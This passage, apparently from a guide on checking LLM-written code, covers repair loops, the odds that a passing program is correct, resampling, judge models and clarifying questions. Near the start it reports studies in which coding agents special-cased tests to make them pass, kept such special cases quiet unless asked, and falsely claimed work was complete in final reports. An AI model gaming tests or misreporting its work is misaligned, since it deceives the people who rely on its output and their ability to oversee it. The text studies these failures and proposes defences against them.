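The agents in Ghosh's main study disclosed all 55 special cases when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. Asking for a report is therefore worthwhile, but the report can be wrong.

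Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records and found nine false claims of completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote that its final program produced the required reports for both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 final reports in which builders admitted partial failure contradicted the records.

### Making repair safer

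Before starting the loop, the tester should compare the generated tests with the request. *SpecGuard* (2026) automates this by translating both into Lean, a proof assistant, and looking for a conflict, though a mistake in the translation could still produce a false result. The repair prompt should also tell the model that a test may be wrong and ask it to report any conflict instead of writing code just to pass the test. In Ghosh's experiment, adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced Sonnet 5.5's exploits from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. The number of ordinary tasks it solved, out of 30, fell only from 29 to 28.

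The tester should withhold some checks from the model. For the March request, the tester could give the model the generated tests and the row-count result but hold back the control total of 200. If the wrong test leads the model to change A into B, the revenue column adds up to 300 and the tester can reject the revision. Once the tester sends that failure back, the model can revise the program to match the control total, so the next version needs a check the model hasn't seen.

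The agent should be able to read the visible tests but not edit them. The safest way to run the final checks is on a copy of the program, using test files the agent never had permission to change. *ExecCritic* (2026) goes further and uses separate agents to write tests and repair the code. The test writer doesn't see the repair attempt, and its tests stay fixed while the other agent revises the code. Both agents can still misread the request in the same way.

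The tester should also keep the previous version and compare its outputs with the new ones on the shop's data and on made-up tables. Repairing C should add a row for customer 3 and change nothing else. The harmful repair of A raises customer 1's revenue by exactly 100, the amount of order 101, which suggests the new version counts the order twice. An average score can hide such changes. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the average on the visible tasks rose from 72.8 to 76.5, while one task's score fell from 97 to 0 and another's from 99 to 5. On hidden cases, the revised agent scored 40.6 and the original scored 55.8.

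A limit of two or three repair rounds is a cautious starting point, though the best number depends on the feedback. In the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, a second round with detailed feedback raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval+ score from 92.1% to 94.5% with ground-truth tests, but lowered it from 81.1% to 79.3% with tests the model had written. The loop should stop early if a revision fails a check that the previous version passed, or if the model keeps returning to the same outputs. In either case, the tester should go back to the last version without unexplained changes and examine the failing check by hand.

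## Deciding whether to accept, reject or ask

Passing a check is evidence that a program is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model writes correct programs and how often the check passes incorrect programs or fails correct ones.

### The chance that a passing program is correct

Suppose 30% of the programs a model generates are correct, and a check passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 285 of the 300 correct ones pass, and so do 140 of the 700 wrong ones. So 67% of the 425 passing programs are correct. A failure is much clearer evidence, since only 15 of the 575 failing programs are correct.

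If *p* is the share of candidates that are correct, *t* the share of correct ones that pass and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass, then

Pr[correct | pass] = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is Bayes' theorem, which is easier to apply using odds because a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by *t*/*f*. Here the odds start at 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and multiplying them by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 gives 2.04, or about two correct programs for every wrong one.

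With the same check, a passing program is correct 98% of the time if *p*, the share of candidates that are correct, is 90%, but only 20% of the time if *p* is 5%. A check that works well on simple requests may therefore pass mostly incorrect programs on hard ones.

Whether 67% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Count the benefit of delivering a correct output as 1, the loss from delivering a wrong one as *c*, and the value of delivering nothing as 0. If an output is correct with probability *v*, delivering it is worthwhile on average when *v* > (1 − *v*)*c*, that is, when

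*v* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a revenue figure has a 67% chance of being right, accepting it breaks even when a wrong figure does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong figure does four times as much harm, the shop needs an 80% chance that the figure is right, so at 67% it is better off with no figure.

### Resampling until something passes

When a candidate fails, the tester can discard it and generate others until one passes. For a single request, this does not change the 67% figure, because the candidate that finally passes is as likely to be correct as one that passed on the first attempt.

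Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a correct program after at most *N* attempts. With *a* = *pt* for the chance that a candidate is correct and passes, and *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* for the chance that it passes at all, the probability is

(*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)*ᴺ*).

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, which is the 67% again.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing passes |
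|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 30.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% |

More attempts mean that the user nearly always receives something, but the chance of receiving a wrong program more than doubles.

Over many requests, resampling lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval or MBPP, then used the larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether they were correct. False accepts became more common as the number of attempts rose. The easy tasks were solved early, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, on which most candidates were wrong.

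Their model of Llama 3.1 8B treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program at each attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. It assumes that the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes at the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, falling to 58% if the first pass comes at the second attempt and 42% if it comes at the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more errors among passing answers that had taken more attempts. A tester should therefore record how many candidates failed before one passed.

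Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even ignoring the expense of generating attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a good deal between models, and the researchers couldn't explain why. For some weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so resampling could not have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's level.

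These experiments used human-written tests and assumed that no correct program failed them. Tests written by a model fail some correct programs and pass some incorrect ones. Repair rounds are also a form of resampling, but they add the risk that the model fits its program to the check.

### Adding a second check

A second check can raise the 67% if it catches wrong programs that the first one missed. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, passing the second check multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, from 2.04 to 9.67, which raises the probability to 91%. The second check adds nothing if it passes exactly the same programs as the first.

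| Wrong programs that pass the second check after passing the first | Candidates that pass both | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 42.5% | 67% |
| Half of them | 34.1% | 79% |
| One in five, as under independence | 29.9% | 91% |

(The last two rows assume that 95% of the correct programs that passed the first check also pass the second.)

For the March request, twenty generated tests with one refund per order are little more use against candidate B than one, because B passes them all. Combining the row-count check with the control total is much more useful, because each catches wrong candidates that the other misses.

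Asking more judges can be as ineffective as adding more tests of the same kind. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%.

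In general, if a majority of *k* calls accepts a share *Tₖ* of the correct answers and *Fₖ* of the wrong ones, then for a given task the extra calls make an accepted answer less reliable when

*Fₖ* / *F*₁ > *Tₖ* / *T*₁.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority verdict accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Nine calls raised the share of GPQA questions answered correctly by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. The benefit of extra verdicts, if any, has to be measured for each kind of task.

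### Measuring a check's error rates

The tester cannot measure *t* and *f* on a live request, because it is not known which candidates are correct, but can estimate them in other ways.

To plant known faults, the tester breaks a program known to be correct in several ways and counts how many broken versions still pass. For the March request, the faults could include deleting the date filter, joining before summing, and starting from the orders instead of the customers. The result estimates *f* for those faults only, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, so it is worth keeping every wrong program that turns up in practice and running new checks on the collection. To see what a second check adds, the tester should run it on the wrong programs that passed the first.

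The tester can calculate *p*, *t* and *f* directly from past tasks with known answers. If the shop's accountant has confirmed the reports for earlier months, the tester can have the model write programs to produce those reports and compare their outputs with the confirmed figures. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured a check this way on 257 programming problems whose solutions were already labelled right or wrong. On average, 8.27% of the wrong solutions passed the original tests, and 2.11% still passed after generated tests were added. Adding tests can never let more wrong programs through, but it can reject more correct ones. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions and also failed three labelled correct. Manual inspection found that those three were in fact wrong, so the known answers may need checking too.

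Results from past tasks can be misleading if those tasks were easier than the current ones, and a single average can hide large differences between tasks. On GPQA, Iyengar predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 candidates using judge error rates pooled across tasks, and 4.6 points using separate rates for each task. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

A person can check a random sample of the accepted cases by hand, working out the right output for each, preferably before seeing what the program produced. This directly estimates the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is what the user most needs to know. The sample must be random, because a reviewer who picks the odd-looking outputs will overestimate the error rate and still miss wrong outputs that look plausible.

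If a sample of 60 outputs contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit for *n* outputs without an error is roughly 3/*n*, the same formula as for comparisons without a disagreement. If one of the 60 outputs is wrong, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

The reviewer should also sample some rejected programs, or false rejects will go unnoticed. If a share *s* of candidates pass, and the hand checks find that *v* of the passing ones and *w* of the failing ones are correct, then

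*t* = *sv* / (*sv* + (1 − *s*)*w*).

In the opening example, *s* is 0.425, *v* is 0.67 and *w* is 0.026, which reproduces the 95%. But this estimate is rough, because 60 failing programs would contain only one or two correct ones on average.

All these measurements stop being valid when the model changes. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false accepts, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. Both findings can hold because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. For example, if GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, and the tests passed every correct program, 97% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be correct,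 compared with 88% of Vicuna-7B's.

### Asking the requester

No check can resolve an ambiguity in the request. Suppose the shop had asked for March revenue per customer with refunds deducted, but had not said which month a refund belongs to. Two carefully written programs could then differ in whether they deduct the refund of 10 that the shop paid on 3 April.

| Reading | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
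|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct a refund in the month of the order | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Deduct a refund in the month of payment | 130 | 80 | 0 |

The tester can find such an input by running the candidates on the shop's data or on made-up tables, and then ask the accountant about the case where their outputs differ: "The shop refunded 10 on 3 April for an order from 2 March. Should customer 1's March revenue be 120 or 130?" The accountant can answer this without reading any code. The tester then discards the candidates that give the other figure and keeps the case as a test, with the accountant's answer as the expected output.

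One answer may not be enough to identify the rule the shop wants. If the accountant says 130, that is consistent with deducting every refund paid in March, including those on February orders, and with deducting only the March refunds on March orders. The shop's data contain no February orders, so the tester has to invent one with a March refund to distinguish the two rules.

#### Choosing the question

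TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested with programmers, asks about the generated test that splits the candidates most evenly. If *G*⁺ and *G*⁻ are the sets of candidates that pass and fail a test, its score is

min(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|) / max(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|).

A test that splits ten candidates five to five scores 1, and one that splits them nine to one scores 1/9. An even split removes half of the candidates whether the user says the test should pass or fail. The user can also say that the case is undefined, which removes none. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes simulations in which an early version of this approach needed an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval to reach a test that matched the user's intention.

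An even split among candidates can also come from a programming error. If half of them contain B's faulty join, the system may ask whether customer 1 brought in 120 or 220, although the request already rules out 220. ClarifyGPT has this weakness because it bases its questions on disagreement among candidates.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question instead. A model lists questions that the request may have left open and gives two plausible answers to each. After discarding questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs agree on it. The system keeps a question if the two answers lead to different outputs on some input. In the refund example, if only one of the three programs for an answer used B's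 join, the other two would outvote it.

CONTRA was tested with four models on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones from the benchmark in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which had already found that models good at writing code aren't necessarily good at asking questions. On average, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched one marked as necessary in the benchmark, compared with 17% of ClarifyGPT's, and CONTRA covered 38% of the necessary questions, compared with 28% for ClarifyGPT. The effect on the finished programs was small. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% were correct, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when the model decided for itself whether to ask.

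Questions based on disagreement between candidate programs also fail when all the candidates share one misreading. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) addresses this by having a model identify each point the task leaves open and write two throwaway programs that differ on it. Running both on a proposed input shows whether they give different outputs. On 40 tasks, each with one known open point, this method produced an input that told the two programs apart for 92.5% of the points. The resulting case captured the intended decision for 85% with one model and 90% with another. Ordinary generated tests are a poor substitute, since 42.7% of 600 test suites contained no test that distinguished the two readings.

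Mitsui records the open point, the input and the user's choice for use in generating later programs. All 210 programs generated with such a record gave the chosen output for the recorded input. When the model received a written rule instead, every failure came from a rule with no stated scope. For the shop, "use the payment date" is such a rule, because it leaves open whether it applies to the February orders.

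#### How well people answer

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short tasks, each with five suggested programs, and asked them to identify the correct one, if any. Each participant used a different assistant for each task.

| What the assistant asked first | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Whether two tests should pass or fail | 84% |
| What the output of two tests should be | 64% |

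Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. The researchers also chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs, so the study shows how good questions help but not how often a system finds them.

People found it harder to supply an output than to judge one. One test asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After such a mistake, the system discards every correct program. Users therefore need an "I don't know" option, and any answer that eliminates all the candidate programs needs to be rechecked.

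*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turns the differences between programs into multiple-choice questions about general behaviour, such as whether a table should have one row per user or one per original record. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to produce an output for a given input. For table transformations, the gap was smaller (93.8% against 86.7%), but the multiple-choice questions took 38 seconds less each, probably because the students didn't have to type out tables.

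The refund question could also be "If the shop pays a refund in a later month, which month's revenue should it reduce?" This wording covers more cases than a choice between 120 and 130, but the figures make the consequence easier to see, so it makes sense to show both. Neither study included accountants or other people without programming experience.

### Translating the program back into a question

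When the requester isn't available, a model can describe what the program does, and the tester can compare the description with the request. Sun, Cai and Kok (2026), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, automate this for SQL in two steps:

1. A model receives the database schema and the query, but not the request, and writes the question that the query appears to answer.
2. The model then receives both questions and says whether they have the same meaning. The score is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes".

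For candidate D, the first step might produce "What was the total value of each customer's March orders?" This question omits refunds, so the mismatch is obvious. Candidate B is more likely to pass. Its query subtracts refunds and sums by customer, so a model could easily describe it as calculating March revenue after refunds, which is what its author intended. Back-translation is better at finding a missing requirement than one that was implemented incorrectly.

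Sun and colleagues used the score to guide up to ten rounds of revision, with CodeLlama-7B writing the programs and GPT-3.5 checking them.

| Benchmark | Revision guided by a critic's score | Back-translation | Execution results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (SQL) | 44.3% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Bird (SQL) | 10.3% | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 29.0% | 22.0% | 41.0% |

The gains on SQL are small enough to be due to chance, and on arithmetic problems the method made results worse. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether two questions meant the same thing in 93.5% of 600 test pairs, so the weak point is probably the translation from code to words. Both models are old, and newer ones should describe code better. The experiment also doesn't show how often back-translation accepts a wrong program, which a tester would need to know before relying on it.

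### When to withhold an answer

Under the rule *v* > *c*/(1 + *c*), more serious mistakes require more evidence. The table gives the required probability for four levels of severity, and the number of hand-checked outputs that would support it at 95% confidence if none were wrong. Choosing the checks is a matter of judgement, because no study has established which combination reaches which level.

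| Use of the output | Cost of a wrong output, relative to the benefit of a right one | Probability required | Checks before accepting | Clean hand-checked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first look at the data | 1 | 50% | Successful run, schema, row coverage | 5 |
| An internal report | 4 | 80% | Also control totals, tests written without the code, and several candidates compared | 14 |
| Invoices or payments | 19 | 95% | Also properties on made-up tables, and open points confirmed by the requester | 59 |
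| Decisions that can't be undone | 99 | 99% | Also a separate calculation by a person or a trusted program | 299 |

The hand-checked outputs should come from similar requests that passed the same checks. A shop that has never measured how reliable its checks are can't claim 95% confidence in an invoice just because the program passed every check in the third row, but it can still have a person verify that invoice.

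The system should withhold the answer when the evidence is insufficient and no further check is feasible, when a check fails and nobody can explain why, or when the request has two readings and it is unclear which is meant. Frequent disagreement among the candidates is a warning sign, as is a pass that came only after many attempts.

Withholding rejected programs also means losing some correct ones. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent had one attempt at each issue and a language model judged its patch. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues without the judge, but only 25.1% when patches needed a score of at least 0.5 to be accepted, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. This loss may be acceptable when a bad patch would do serious damage, but not when someone will review the patch anyway.

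The lost answers may also be the ones that users need most. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, filtered programs for training data and found that requiring programs to pass more generated tests removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems. A system that withholds answers should therefore report how many requests it answers and how many of those answers are correct, by type of request if possible.

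An unanswered question doesn't require withholding every result. In the version of the March request without the refund rule, customers 2 and 3 have revenue of 80 and 0 under both readings. The shop can use those two figures immediately, with a note that customer 1's revenue is either 120 or 130, depending on a question the accountant hasn't answered yet.
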